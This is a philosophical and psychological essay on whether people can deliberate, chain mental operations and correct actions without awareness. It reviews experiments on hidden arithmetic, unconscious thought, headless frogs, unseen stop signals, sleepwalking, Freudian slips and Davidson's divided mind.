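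*A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) describes a computer model of the workspace built from simulated nerve cells. Information in the model's workspace lasts and can go to whichever process the task requires, while information outside it fades quickly and doesn't spread far. The model can carry out three tasks made up of different chains of operations. This shows that a workspace could chain operations, though the simulated one presumably does so without any felt experience. Testing the theory's further claim, that people are conscious of whatever is in the workspace, requires evidence from people.

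### Five steps of a good decision

Several options raise a related difficulty, because the person has to gather information from many places and combine it. Lumer divides the ideal decision into five steps, which for the lecturer would look like this:

1. Find the options. He could open the window, open the door, turn down the radiator or finish early.
2. Find the consequences of each. Opening the window would let in fresh air, but also traffic noise that might spoil the recording.
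3. Estimate how probable each consequence is.
4. Evaluate the consequences by what he cares about.
5. Integrate all this into a judgement about which option is best.

Hardly anyone goes through all five in full, and Lumer thinks it would often be irrational to spend the time. He asks which of them a person could do well without awareness. The first two draw on knowledge scattered across the mind, such as what the lecturer knows about radiators, microphones and the patience of students. Lumer argues that only the global workspace gives access to all of it. The other three require exact procedures, which he thinks people can carry out accurately only consciously. Even someone who takes the first idea that occurs to him benefits from being conscious of it, because a decision he is about to make is then in the workspace, where it is open to objections based on the rest of what he knows.

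This is why Lumer thinks that non-conscious deliberation weighs only one option and one desired result against doing nothing. Most of the terms in V(a), the formula for the value of an action, are then missing. Suppose the window is certain to let in fresh air, worth 5 to the lecturer, and has a 50% chance of ruining the recording, worth −12. Doing nothing is worth 0. The full calculation gives

V(open) = 1 × 5 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1

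and he should leave the window shut. A process that considers only the fresh air arrives at 5, and he opens it.

The short version has the same form as the long one, with fewer terms. Conscious decisions are often just as short, and Lumer allows for a range from an immediate choice to a full comparison of complex plans. A person who consciously opens a window usually doesn't consider the radiator either. If Lumer is right, the difference is that thinking of the window consciously gives the microphone a chance to come to mind. He adds that people partly monitor the actions they take without deliberating, and can often interrupt one when they notice it going wrong.

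Lumer's argument is strongest for the first two steps, where the range of relevant information matters, and weaker for the other three. A narrow process can still be exact, as a pocket calculator is. A rat that stops pressing a lever for devalued food seems to combine what it knows about the lever with how much it likes the food, though we don't know whether it does so consciously. Lumer also derives the limit to one option mainly from workspace theory, so his account doesn't independently support that theory.

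### "Yes It Can"

The Israeli psychologist Ran Hassin attributes much more to unconscious processes. In *Yes It Can* (2013), he proposes that they can perform the same fundamental, high-level functions as conscious ones. Because conscious thought can handle very little at once and may have evolved late, he doubts that all of these functions depend on it. He reviews evidence that people can control their attention, pursue goals and reason without awareness.

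Hassin thinks that conscious and unconscious processes are very similar in what they compute but may differ in the steps by which they compute it, a distinction he borrows from the vision scientist David Marr. Lumer's position is almost the reverse, since he thinks that unconscious deliberation works in much the same way as conscious deliberation but achieves far less. Both could call their view a shared-form claim, but evidence for one view need not support the other.

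In *Definitely maybe*, Hesselmann and Moors (2015) object that Hassin's review leaves out the conflicting evidence. For example, the review includes his own finding that seeing a national flag can change people's political attitudes without their noticing its influence, which a large preregistered project later failed to repeat for visible American flags. They also think that social psychologists have changed the meaning of "unconscious". Cognitive psychologists used it for stimuli that people don't perceive, but social psychologists often use it for visible stimuli whose influence people don't notice, and frequently assume this unawareness without testing it.

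In *Definitely maybe*, a reply with the same main title, Goldstein and Hassin (2017) accept several of these points but defend the wider meaning. They argue that invisible stimuli can reveal only a fraction of what people do without awareness. This seems right, and the lecturer is an example, since he can see the window. But it leaves Hassin with a practical problem. Researchers who hide the stimulus can check awareness fairly strictly but have to work with weak signals. Visible stimuli give strong signals but make it much harder to establish that a person was unaware of the process, and many of the best-known results obtained with them have failed to replicate.

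Goldstein and Hassin also question what a failure would prove. If people never manage some task when they are unaware of the stimulus, consciousness might make the task possible, or some other factor might produce both the consciousness and the success. For instance, experimenters used to show hidden stimuli only very briefly, so they could easily have attributed failures to a lack of awareness when the real cause was a lack of time. The weak-signal explanation of Sackur and Dehaene's result has the same structure, and it is a good objection to the claim that consciousness *causes* chaining. But if unaware people never chained two steps, whatever the cause, the boldest version of the shared-form claim would still be false.

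Hassin's recipe for testing his principle also leaves out the combining of operations, which deliberation depends on. As Hesselmann and Moors describe it, the researcher reduces an operation to its basic functions and tests those under conditions that allow them to occur without awareness. For Sackur and Dehaene's task, this would mean testing the addition and the comparison separately, and both would pass. Hassin's principle could therefore hold for every part of deliberation but not for deliberation as a whole.

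### Hidden arithmetic

Hassin and his colleagues did test a combination, in the most direct challenge to Sackur and Dehaene. *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (Sklar, Levy and colleagues, 2012) used continuous flash suppression, the flashing-pattern technique that Skora and colleagues later tried with hidden cues, to show people a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for up to two seconds without their noticing it. A visible number then appeared, and participants read it aloud. If they had solved the hidden sum, they should have been quicker to say "two" than another number. To solve it in the ordinary way, they would have had to subtract 3 from 9, remember the 6, and subtract 4.

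People responded faster when the visible number was the answer to a hidden subtraction, by an estimated 15 milliseconds or so for someone whose awareness was at chance. A second experiment, with problems shown for 1 or 1.3 seconds, produced a similar result. Hidden additions of three digits had no effect in either experiment, which is odd because people in a pilot study had solved visible additions faster than visible subtractions. Sklar and colleagues suggested that people might have solved the additions so quickly that the answers had faded by the time the visible number appeared. Shorter presentations should then have helped, but they made no difference.

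They did find an effect for additions of two single-digit numbers when they changed the task. After a hidden "8 + 7 =", participants judged whether a visible sum such as "9 + 6 = 15" was correct. Participants made mistakes on 3.2% of trials when the hidden sum had the same answer as the visible one and 4.4% when it didn't. They were already consciously trying to check sums, and the hidden sum involved only one operation, so this result provides little evidence about chaining.

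The effects for three-digit subtraction were small, and several researchers have questioned them. Sklar and colleagues excluded participants who did better than chance on a test of awareness, which can produce the selection error that also affects studies of learning from hidden cues. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2017) uses the first subtraction experiment to illustrate that error. In the second experiment, the remaining participants still scored above chance as a group. Sklar and colleagues anticipated the objection that awareness might explain the effect, and noted that participants who scored higher on awareness showed a smaller effect.

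In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Moors and Hesselmann (2017) reanalysed Sklar and colleagues' data and found weaker evidence than originally reported. They treated the visible numbers, as well as the participants, as a sample that could have turned out differently. People may say some numbers faster than others, and if those numbers happened to be correct answers more often, the difference in speed could look like unconscious subtraction.

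Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reported that a journal had retracted one replication of the experiment because its results were not reproducible, and quoted Moors's view that "no strong evidence exists for unconscious arithmetic". The corrected version, *A direct replication* (Karpinski and colleagues, 2018), tested 94 people with the same method, whereas the first subtraction experiment had analysed fewer than 20. FORRT's entry for *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* lists this replication as a success and quotes its conclusion that the effect of subtraction was real but weak.

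A related claim, which did much worse, came from François Ric and Dominique Muller, who reported in 2012 that people could follow an instruction they had not seen. A hidden word told participants either to add two hidden digits or merely to represent them. After "add" and the digits 2 and 3, participants responded more quickly to a visible 5. To do this, they would have had to read the instruction, keep it in mind, switch to the right task and carry it out on the digits, all without awareness. This is closer to practical reasoning than solving a sum, because they would have been following an instruction.

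Tal and Mudrik repeated the experiment twice, with three times as many trials as the original and 126 participants in each main analysis. The original awareness check asked people to guess which of 25 pairs of digits they had seen, which is hard even for someone who has glimpsed one digit. It did not test whether they had seen the instruction. Tal and Mudrik added stricter tests. In their first experiment, they also adjusted the display for each person to make the hidden stimuli as strong as possible without becoming visible. They found no sign of addition in either experiment. In the combined data on response speed, the results were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

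In the second experiment, a close copy of the original, participants could tell the hidden instructions apart better than chance, even on trials where they said they had seen nothing. Their d′ was 0.50, which means about 60% correct for someone with no bias. They were therefore picking up some information about the instruction but still didn't act on it. This makes a completely ineffective stimulus a less likely explanation for the failure, although information strong enough for a guess may be too weak to start a calculation. Tal and Mudrik can't say whether participants failed to follow the instruction, add the digits or remember the answer for the 1.2 seconds before the visible number appeared.

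Researchers dispute how much the brain can extract from a flash-suppressed image. Hesselmann and Moors cite brain scans in which the flashing patterns sharply reduced the response to the hidden image at an early stage of vision, perhaps leaving only a loose collection of simple features. If so, there is no reason to expect such an image to support subtraction. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, still described the findings from this method as "strikingly heterogeneous".

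There is therefore good evidence that people can make one comparison with a hidden number, but the evidence that they can chain two operations on hidden numbers is mainly a weak effect for subtraction that appears, for no clear reason, to be missing for addition. I would not base an account of practical reasoning on that effect. Unconscious chaining would be credible only if a preregistered experiment found the effect for both addition and subtraction, and with a range of answers.

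### Leaving a complex choice to unconscious thought

According to one well-known theory, non-conscious processes are better than conscious deliberation at comparing many options. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues published the main experiments in 2006. In one of them, participants read about four cars, each with either 4 or 12 features, and the best car had the largest share of good features. Some participants then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. With 12 features, those who had solved anagrams chose the best car more often than those who had thought about the choice.

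Dijksterhuis proposed that unconscious thought continued during the anagrams. In Gilhooly's summary, conscious thought is exact but handles one thing at a time, while unconscious thought is inexact but handles many in parallel. Four cars with 12 features each make 48 pieces of information, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once. If the theory is right, Lumer's limit of one option and one desired result is far too low.

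The evidence initially looked favourable. Gilhooly cites a meta-analysis of 92 studies of decisions, which found that people distracted straight after receiving the information had an average advantage of 0.224 on a version of Cohen's d. This means that about 59 in 100 distracted people would do better than the average of the comparison group. But the advantage was greater when the distraction was shorter, whereas a process working through 48 features ought to benefit from more time.

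Nieuwenstein and colleagues then examined the claim in *On making the right choice* (2015), which combined another meta-analysis with a new experiment on 399 people. They ran the experiment under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable and found no advantage for distraction. In their meta-analysis, the reports of an advantage came from studies with small samples. They concluded that no reliable evidence supported the idea that people decide better after a distraction than after deliberating. Goldstein and Hassin cite both meta-analyses in defending "Yes It Can", but the large experiment should carry more weight because it doesn't depend on which earlier studies were published.

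Even if the advantage were real, it could have other explanations. Participants read every feature consciously and knew they were going to choose, so they could have formed an impression of each car as they read. Those who solved anagrams might then have reported that impression, while those who kept thinking changed their minds. The scoring is also questionable. The car with the most good features is not necessarily the best one for somebody who cares mainly about fuel costs, and deliberation would let her choose on that basis.

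Distraction seems to help with finding options. In a typical experiment, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Psychologists use the term "incubation" for setting a problem aside and returning to it. Gilhooly cites a meta-analysis of 117 studies in which a break after some initial work improved performance by an average d of 0.29. The break might have helped because people forgot an unhelpful approach, or because they secretly kept thinking about the brick. To test the first explanation, Gilhooly and his colleagues put the break straight after the instructions, before anyone had an approach to forget, and it helped even more than a later break. People also did as well on the tasks that filled the break as others who hadn't been given the brick problem, so they probably weren't neglecting those tasks to think about the brick.

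Published studies may exaggerate this benefit too, as they did with goal priming. If the benefit is real, then under Gilhooly's explanation, non-conscious processes play a modest but useful part in practical reasoning. The goal stays active outside consciousness, and activation spreads from it through associated ideas until one is strong enough to come to mind. A person can find a new use for a brick this way without making a chain of inferences or comparing the new use with others.

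## Carrying out and correcting an action without awareness

After choosing an action, a person still has to carry it out and change it if something gets in the way. Frogs can do some of this without a brain. In *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853), the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported that a frog whose head has been cut off will wipe away a drop of acid put on its skin. If one leg can't reach the spot, the frog will often use the other.

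### The headless frog

Pflüger cut through the spinal cords of several hundred large frogs just below the brain. He then put acetic acid on the inside of a frog's thigh, above the knee. The frog bent that leg and rubbed the spot with the back of its toes, a movement Pflüger saw 40 or 50 times. In other frogs, he cut off the lower part of the leg before putting acid in the same place. At first these frogs moved the stump as if the foot were still there. Then their movements became restless, and quite often they stretched out the damaged leg and wiped the acid off with the sole of the other foot. Some rubbed the thigh against their side instead, and others never managed to wipe the acid off. When a frog seemed to be failing, Pflüger sometimes pressed its good foot against the irritated thigh, away from the acid, and let go. The frog then moved the foot to the acid by itself.

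Pflüger knew that a movement can be useful without being conscious, so he looked for a better sign of consciousness. He argued that a mechanism runs through the same phases whenever something sets it off, even if it no longer achieves anything, whereas a willed movement gives way to another when it fails. Because his frogs changed their movements, he concluded that the spinal cord can feel and will, and that a knife can divide consciousness, so that a kitten with a severed spinal cord has two "souls".

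The philosopher Hermann Lotze thought that such movements belong to the body's equipment. Pflüger quotes his earlier remark that a person asked how to get something out of the windpipe would probably suggest surgery before coughing. According to *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016), Lotze responded to the leg experiment by suggesting that life had trained the frog's nervous system before it lost its head. One difficulty is that brainless frogs cope with positions they can hardly have practised. If an experimenter lays a frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg to the same odd angle and wipes. But Lotze only needs the frog to have a general way of bringing a foot to an irritated spot. People can scratch an itch in a posture they have never been in without working out how.

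In 1869 another German physiologist, Friedrich Goltz, tried heat instead of acid. *Boiling frog*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that a frog without a brain stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached 25 °C. If the spinal cord could feel discomfort and choose a way to end it, the brainless frog should have tried to escape too. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, a letter from the ensuing dispute, offers a simpler explanation. Slowly heated water is a far weaker stimulus than acid, and the frogs also reacted less to chemicals in the later stages of heating. Other experimenters of the time reported that even intact frogs stayed in the water. Goltz's result is therefore only weak evidence against Pflüger's view.

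The argument about consciousness ended in deadlock. Pflüger's ally G. H. Lewes argued in 1859 that any behaviour that people accept as a sign of will in a whole frog will also appear in a headless one, so they must grant will to both or to neither. In the 1870s the English biologist T. H. Huxley agreed that the headless frogs' behaviour was purposive but denied that this made them conscious. He accepted that consciousness therefore doesn't control behaviour in whole animals or people either. Klein thinks no experiment could have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about whether any behaviour is a sign of consciousness.

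### A change of means

Whether the frog reasons from means to ends is a separate question, and an easier one to investigate. Its behaviour fits such reasoning, since it uses one foot to get rid of the sting and, when that fails, uses the other. But a set of ready-made responses could produce the same behaviour. The frog might wipe with the nearer foot and, if the stinging continues, run through other movements until the stinging stops.

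Pflüger considered whether acid left on the skin for longer might irritate the nerves more strongly and set off further reflexes. To test this, he repeatedly put fresh acid on frogs with both legs intact, and they kept using the same foot until the skin went numb. The comparison is imperfect, because an intact frog gets some relief from every wipe, even if more acid follows, while a frog waving a stump gets none. A mechanism that changes the movement whenever a wipe brings no relief would produce both results.

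If a frog had learned that only its other foot works, it should use that foot straight away the next time, without waving the stump first. Pflüger doesn't report testing this. The frogs he helped come closest, but by moving the foot he may just have put it where an ordinary wiping movement would reach the acid.

Goltz saw more impressive behaviour. In Klein's account, a brainless frog swimming to the surface came up under an upturned jar, swam back down past the rim, and surfaced outside it. Another frog, which had lost only its cerebral hemispheres, hopped towards a window when Goltz irritated its hind legs. It went round a barrier, and found a new path when he moved the barrier. Such results depend greatly on how much of the brain remains, and early reports were often vague about this. By 1870 Huxley could say that a frog without its hemispheres sees, jumps and swims but does nothing unprompted,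 and that it loses its accuracy if its optic lobes are also removed. The change of legs requires the least brain, since William Rutherford reported in 1871 that it persists after a cut below the brainstem.

### Feedback control

Engineers can build devices that correct themselves without any reasoning. A feedback controller compares the present state with a target and acts to reduce the difference:

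correction = k × (target − present state)

The number k sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the lecturer's hand is 20 cm from the window catch and k is 0.5, so each correction closes half the gap. The distance falls to 10 cm, then 5, then 2.5. If somebody jogs his arm and the gap grows to 15 cm, the next correction reduces it to 7.5. The controller needs no plan for this because it responds to the gap, whatever caused it.

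This has much in common with means-end reasoning. The movement depends on a result, varies with the circumstances and stops once the result is achieved. The same target can also produce quite different movements from different starting points, which is much of why the frog looks intelligent.

The controller lacks a means-end belief. Its designer, or evolution, has fixed which way it pushes, and nothing in it represents what pushing does. If a computer mouse were reversed, so that pushing it left sent the cursor right, a controller with the same k would widen a gap of 20 cm to 30, then 45. A person who learned of the reversal could change direction at once. Some controllers can detect a reversal and adjust, but those store some information about what their actions cause.

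A simple controller also can't make a detour, since it never increases the gap in order to close it later. The frog in the jar did move away from the surface to get there, but a response such as "dive when something blocks the way up" would be enough to free it, so we need not suppose that it pictured the route. A controller also doesn't evaluate whether its target is worth reaching. The lecturer's hand would keep closing on the catch even if the open window would ruin the recording, unless some other process in him stopped it.

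Lumer notes that people seldom intend the details of how they carry out an action, and that the brain handles these details automatically, mostly in areas not involved in deciding. He doesn't think this threatens people's control over what they do. The lecturer still opens the window himself, even if his motor system shapes his grip automatically.

### Who is guiding the movement

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished purposive movements that an agent guides from those guided by a mechanism in the agent's body. A movement is purposive if it adjusts to compensate for things that would otherwise throw it off course. When the light fades, a mechanism in a woman's body widens her pupils, which is purposive, but she guides the movement herself when she reaches for the lamp. Guiding doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill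 may be content with the car's speed and direction and leave the controls alone, yet he is guiding it as long as he is ready to step in. Guiding doesn't require human thought either, since a spider guides its own legs when it walks, though not when a boy pulls them with strings.

If the lecturer would have stopped on hearing a student shout that the window frame was loose, he resembles the driver. The headless frog is harder to classify. Its wiping is purposive, but the frog might be guiding it, or only a process in its spinal cord might be, just as a process in the woman's body controls her pupils. Frankfurt separates the problem of what makes a movement purposive from the problem of what makes the guidance the agent's own. His examples illustrate the second problem but don't provide a test for whether the guidance is the agent's.

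Pflüger made an observation that bears on Bayne's requirement that a person's goal should respond to her other aims. In early spring, a male frog clasps a female so firmly that he holds on even after an experimenter has cut his spinal cord below the brain. When Pflüger put acid on one of the male's arms, the frog let go with that arm only, wiped it with a hind foot, and clasped her again. He seems to have adjusted his pursuit of one goal to accommodate another, but a strong reflex that briefly interrupted a weaker one in the same limb would look the same, and there is no sign that the frog compared the two goals.

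### Unseen signals to stop

In people, experimenters can hide a signal instead of intervening in the brain. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, Wokke, van Gaal and colleagues (2011) tested whether an unseen signal could affect an action according to the signal's current meaning. Participants had to press a button quickly for one shape and hold back for another. At the start of each trial, a visible cue showed whether a square or a diamond would mean "stop". A square or diamond then appeared briefly, followed by a visible one that kept participants from seeing the first and indicated whether to press.

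The team tested 27 people and excluded three who could guess the hidden shapes slightly better than chance. The other 24 guessed right 49.3% of the time. When the visible shape meant "stop", they held back about 70% of the time, and the rate was 10.8% higher after a hidden stop shape than after a hidden go shape. When the visible shape meant "go", a hidden stop shape slowed their responses, by an estimated 7.8 milliseconds for someone with no ability to detect it. Dividing each average effect by its spread across participants gives about 1.3 for stopping and 0.8 for slowing, so both effects were fairly consistent from person to person, though the slowing was small. Recordings of electrical activity over the front of the head showed a weaker version of the pattern that visible stop signals produce.

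A learned link between a shape and a response can't explain this, because a diamond that meant "stop" on one trial could mean "go" on the next. The effects were no smaller when the meaning had just changed, which distinguishes them from habit. In experiments by Skora and colleagues, by contrast, people could not use a masked symbol whose meaning they had learned. One likely reason for the difference is that Wokke and colleagues gave people the rule moments beforehand, and the hidden shape only had to bias a response to a shape they could see.

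However, the flexibility came from the cue, which all participants saw. They consciously prepared to stop when shown a diamond, for example, and the hidden diamond then triggered the prepared response. The diamond did not have to convey the goal or why stopping would help. Wokke and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing next whether an unseen stimulus can itself set the task. In later experiments with the hidden instruction to add, Tal and Mudrik found no sign that it can.

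### Adjusting to an unseen conflict

People also adjust how they do a task when something interferes with it. Suppose the task is to press one key for the digit 1 and another for 9, and an irrelevant digit appears just beforehand. A 9 before a 1 slows people down. On the trial after such a conflict, the irrelevant digit affects them less, as if they had tightened their attention. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and many theories hold that it requires consciousness. In global workspace theory, for instance, an unseen digit should stay within a specialised process and not change how the person does the task as a whole.

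Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche (2013), in *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation*, tested this with 65 students and analysed data from 56 of them. The irrelevant character (a 1, a 9 or a neutral X) appeared for 33 milliseconds. In one part of the experiment a mask hid it. In the other, a blank screen replaced the mask, so the character stayed visible. The masked part always came first so that participants would not know to look for the character.

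With visible digits, a conflicting digit slowed people by 109 milliseconds compared with a matching one if the previous trial had no conflict, and by 83 milliseconds if it did. With masked digits, the slowdown fell from 20 milliseconds to 8 after a conflict. Divided by its spread across participants, the reduction after a conflict was about 0.5 with visible digits and 0.36 with masked ones.

The masked result is less secure than it appears. When the researchers analyzed the masked part alone, the pattern was statistically significant only if they left out the neutral trials (p = 0.009, compared with p = 0.12 when they included them). Several earlier experiments had found no adaptation to unseen conflicts, and Desender and colleagues counted only one that had found it convincingly. The 12-millisecond difference could also have other causes. With only two digits and two keys, some trials exactly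 repeat the one before, which can speed people up. Participants may also have noticed that a response felt awkward without knowing why, in which case they were aware of the conflict but not of its cause.

If the effect is real, it is a kind of feedback. When interference rises, the brain filters more strictly, and interference falls. Participants pursued a goal better without knowing what had interfered with it, but they had consciously adopted the goal, as they had in the stopping experiment. Both studies are therefore evidence about carrying out an intention, and leave open whether a person could form one without awareness.

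### Sleepwalking

Sleepwalkers are unaware of much more than these participants, who were wide awake and missed only a shape or a digit. They get up from deep sleep with their eyes open, and may dress, eat, rearrange furniture or leave the house. In a notorious case from 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks fell asleep at home, then drove about 20 km to his parents-in-law's house, attacked them both and killed his mother-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. Keeping a car on the road for that long takes continual correction, although he knew the route. Nobody recorded his brain activity, so the verdict does not prove that he was asleep throughout.

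Brain imaging of sleepwalking is rare, because the person has to sleepwalk at the right moment. In *SPECT during Sleepwalking* (2000), Bassetti, Vella and colleagues reported a scan of a 16-year-old sleepwalker. They injected a tracer shortly after he got up, so that the scan could later show where blood had been flowing in his brain. Blood flow was more than 25% higher than in his ordinary deep sleep in part of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and in the posterior cingulate cortex. Large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex, which people use to plan and keep track of what they are doing, remained less active than in people who are awake. This fits the idea that a sleepwalker can carry out actions but not think them over. But this is one scan of one person, and activity in a region doesn't show what the region was doing.

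Sleepwalkers cope unevenly with their surroundings. Many walk around chairs and open doors, at least in homes they know, but some walk into glass, climb out of upstairs windows or urinate in a wardrobe. Most of the evidence comes from relatives' stories, and the relatives didn't choose the obstacles and may misremember them. An experiment would put something new in a sleepwalker's path and test whether the sleepwalker found another way to the same place.

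Pflüger tried something similar on a three-year-old boy asleep in bed. When he tickled the boy's left nostril with a feather, the boy rubbed it with his left hand and kept using that hand for as long as the tickling lasted, until he woke. Pflüger then gently held the left arm down under a pillow and tickled the same nostril. The arm moved but couldn't get free, and the boy pulled a face and reached across with his right hand. This change of hands parallels the frog's change of legs and has the same two explanations. Pflüger also could not measure how deeply the boy slept, so the boy may have been half awake by then.

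Pflüger himself thought that sleep dims consciousness without abolishing it. He cites the French naturalist Georges Cuvier, who pointed out that a sleeper may have had sensations even if he can't remember them. Cuvier's point weakens the usual evidence that sleepwalkers are unaware, which is that they remember nothing in the morning. And when Oudiette and colleagues interviewed adult patients for a 2009 study, most could recall something like a dream from at least one episode, often of a danger they had to escape. A man who dreams that the ceiling is falling and drags his wife out of bed has picked a sensible means to his end, given what he believes. But he was aware of the danger, as he saw it, and of what he was trying to do about it, so his case can't show that people reason from means to ends without awareness.

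## Repressed motives: planning or wish-fulfilment

Sigmund Freud, the Viennese doctor who founded psychoanalysis, was interested in people who break an ornament or take out the wrong key while awake and don't know why. He traced many such mishaps to repressed motives. Sometimes he wrote as if a repressed motive could make a plan and carry it out. Yet in his main essay on the subject, his description of the unconscious seems to leave no room for planning.

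### Slips with a purpose

Freud's sister once admired his desk but told him that the inkstand didn't match and that he should get a prettier one. A few hours later he sat down to write and clumsily swept the inkstand's marble cover to the floor, breaking it but missing all the bronze and terracotta figures nearby. In *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*, Freud (1901) asks whether he had concluded that his sister meant to give him a new inkstand, and had broken the old one to make sure that she did. If so, he had reasoned from an end to a means without knowing it, with the gift as an intermediate step.

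A young engineer supplied a case with better evidence. He and a colleague, F., were tired of a long series of experiments, and F. said half jokingly that he hoped the machine would fail so that they could go home early. F. was working the valve of a hydraulic press. When the leader called "Stop!", he turned it with all his strength in the wrong direction, a pipe burst, and work was over. Somebody had heard F.'s wish before the accident, whereas Freud had to infer his intentions toward the inkstand from the result. But people do turn valves the wrong way when someone shouts, and the engineer would probably not have reported a mistake that kept everyone late.

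Other mishaps in the book achieve nothing. At some patients' doors, Freud would take out his own house key, which couldn't open them. He noticed that this happened only where the patient thought well of him, and took it to mean "Here I feel at home". Another time, after good news about a relative who had been very ill, he flung a slipper from his foot and smashed a small marble Venus. He explained this as a thank-offering. The relative was already getting better, so breaking the statue can't have been a means to her recovery.

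Freud thought all these mishaps served a purpose. But only the inkstand and the valve fit the practical syllogism, because in those two cases the action could bring about what the person wanted. With the key and the Venus, the person expressed a wish or acted it out.

A regular pattern doesn't establish a hidden motive either. Hans Sachs, a colleague in Vienna, recorded his own mistakes with keys and found that he regularly took out his house key at the office door, but only once took out his office key at home. He may have preferred to be at home, but he kept the keys in different pockets, and the house key may just have been easier to reach.

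Freud found hypnosis more convincing than any slip. LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’* (2010) quotes his description of a doctor who hypnotised a hospital patient and told him to hold the doctor's open umbrella over him when the doctor returned to the ward. The patient did so, though he was no longer hypnotised. When the doctor asked why, he said with embarrassment that he had thought the doctor would want the umbrella open before going out into the rain. A person can evidently act on an instruction he can't report, and make up a reason afterwards. But the doctor had told the patient what to do and when, so the patient didn't have to work out how to achieve a goal.

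### The unconscious of 1915

In his essay "The Unconscious", Freud distinguishes two groups of unconscious processes. Some are latent, like the memories and purposes a person isn't thinking about. These differ from conscious processes only in not being conscious, and the lecturer's wish for fresh air would belong to this group. Others are repressed, and if they became conscious, they would stand out from the other conscious processes "in the crudest contrast".

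Freud considers explaining a person's puzzling actions as if they belonged to somebody else, with a mental life of his own. But he sees that this would only give the person a second consciousness, and then perhaps a third and a fourth. He rejects the idea because the processes he is interested in have features that seem alien to consciousness. An encyclopedia entry on the essay, *Unconscious, The*, quotes his list of four:

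- Exemption from contradiction: wishes that can't both come true exist side by side.
- Primary process: the energy attached to one idea passes easily to another, so that one thing can stand in for something else.
- Timelessness: the processes have no order in time, and its passage doesn't change them.
- Psychical reality in place of external reality: what a person imagines counts as much as what is the case.

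A person could not plan successfully under these conditions. She couldn't give up one aim for the sake of another, because she would not notice that they conflict. She couldn't put steps in order, or drop an aim that had long stopped being worth pursuing. She wouldn't learn from experience which means work, because an imagined success would count the same as a real one. She would be left with wish-fulfilment, the easing of a desire by imagining or symbolically enacting its satisfaction.

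Freud's list is a poor description of non-conscious processes in general. Wokke and colleagues' participants responded to an unseen shape according to what it had come to mean a moment earlier, so the process was hardly timeless. But Freud was writing about repressed wishes, and people have no motive to repress a shape.

### Reaching for the chair

Freud gives an example from his own life that fits both of his lines of thought. At a friend's house he met a young woman who had made no impression on him a year earlier. This time he felt a fondness he had long thought was gone, and it made him cheerful and talkative. When her elderly uncle came in, they both jumped up to fetch him a chair. She was nearer and quicker, and picked it up with its back towards her and her hands on the edge of the seat. Freud still tried to carry it, and ended up directly behind her with both arms around her, his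 hands briefly touching her lap. He let go at once, and nobody noticed that he had skilfully exploited his own clumsiness.

As a piece of hidden planning, the episode looks like this:

- End: to embrace her.
- Means-end belief: reaching for the chair from behind her would put his arms around her.
- Conclusion: he reaches for the chair from behind her.

He can't have formed this plan before she picked up the chair, because it depends on how she was holding it. He would have had to notice the opportunity and act on it unconsciously, within a second or two, while consciously thinking of the uncle. That isn't absurd, because it takes only a single step, which even Lumer, who has a low opinion of non-conscious deliberation, would allow. Lumer also suggests that a Freudian slip might meet all the usual conditions for an action, with unconscious states filling every role, although the person wouldn't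 recognise it as something he had done.

On the wish-fulfilment reading, Freud had no belief about how to satisfy his wish to hold her. The wish made him slow to let go of the chair and drew him towards her, and he ended up in a position enough like an embrace to ease it. It was hardly a real embrace, since she was carrying the chair and had not invited it, so only someone who substitutes imagination for reality would count it as a success.

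The two readings imply different behavior if the circumstances change. Suppose she had put the chair down and stepped aside just before he reached it. A planner would have left the chair alone and perhaps found a reason to help her with her coat. A man whose wish accepts substitutes might have grasped the chair where her hands had been, and felt better for it. Or suppose he had learned something that made the embrace unwelcome, such as that she had an infectious disease. A planner would have kept his distance, as a rat stops pressing the lever once it knows that the food is bad.

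None of this happened, so we can't tell from Freud's account which reading is right. We can't rule out an accident either. Anyone who reaches around a woman for the seat of a chair she is holding will briefly have his arms around her, and Freud consciously wanted to carry the chair. He also knew about his fondness at the time and was trying to work out its source. At most, then, he was unaware of the link between the fondness and the movement.

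### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson tried to explain how a motive can influence a person without being one of his reasons. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson 2004), he borrows an example from one of Freud's case histories. A man in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. So far, he has a reason for everything he does.

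Davidson then supposes that the man thinks the trip back isn't worth the time. The man also accepts the principle that he should do whatever he judges best, all things considered, but he goes back anyway. His desire to move the branch is a reason for going, though he considers it weaker than his reasons for staying on the tram. The desire also causes him to ignore his principle, without being a reason to reject it.

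One person's desire often causes another's without being a reason for it. If a man grows a beautiful flower to lure his neighbour into the garden, and she comes in to look at it, his desire has caused hers. But it isn't her reason for coming, since she may know nothing about it. Davidson proposes that something similar can happen within one person if the mind has somewhat independent parts. Each part contains beliefs, desires and expectations that support one another and can lead to action in the usual way. One part can affect another as a mere cause, without giving it a reason. He denies that the parts are little people in the head, since they overlap and the same belief can belong to more than one.

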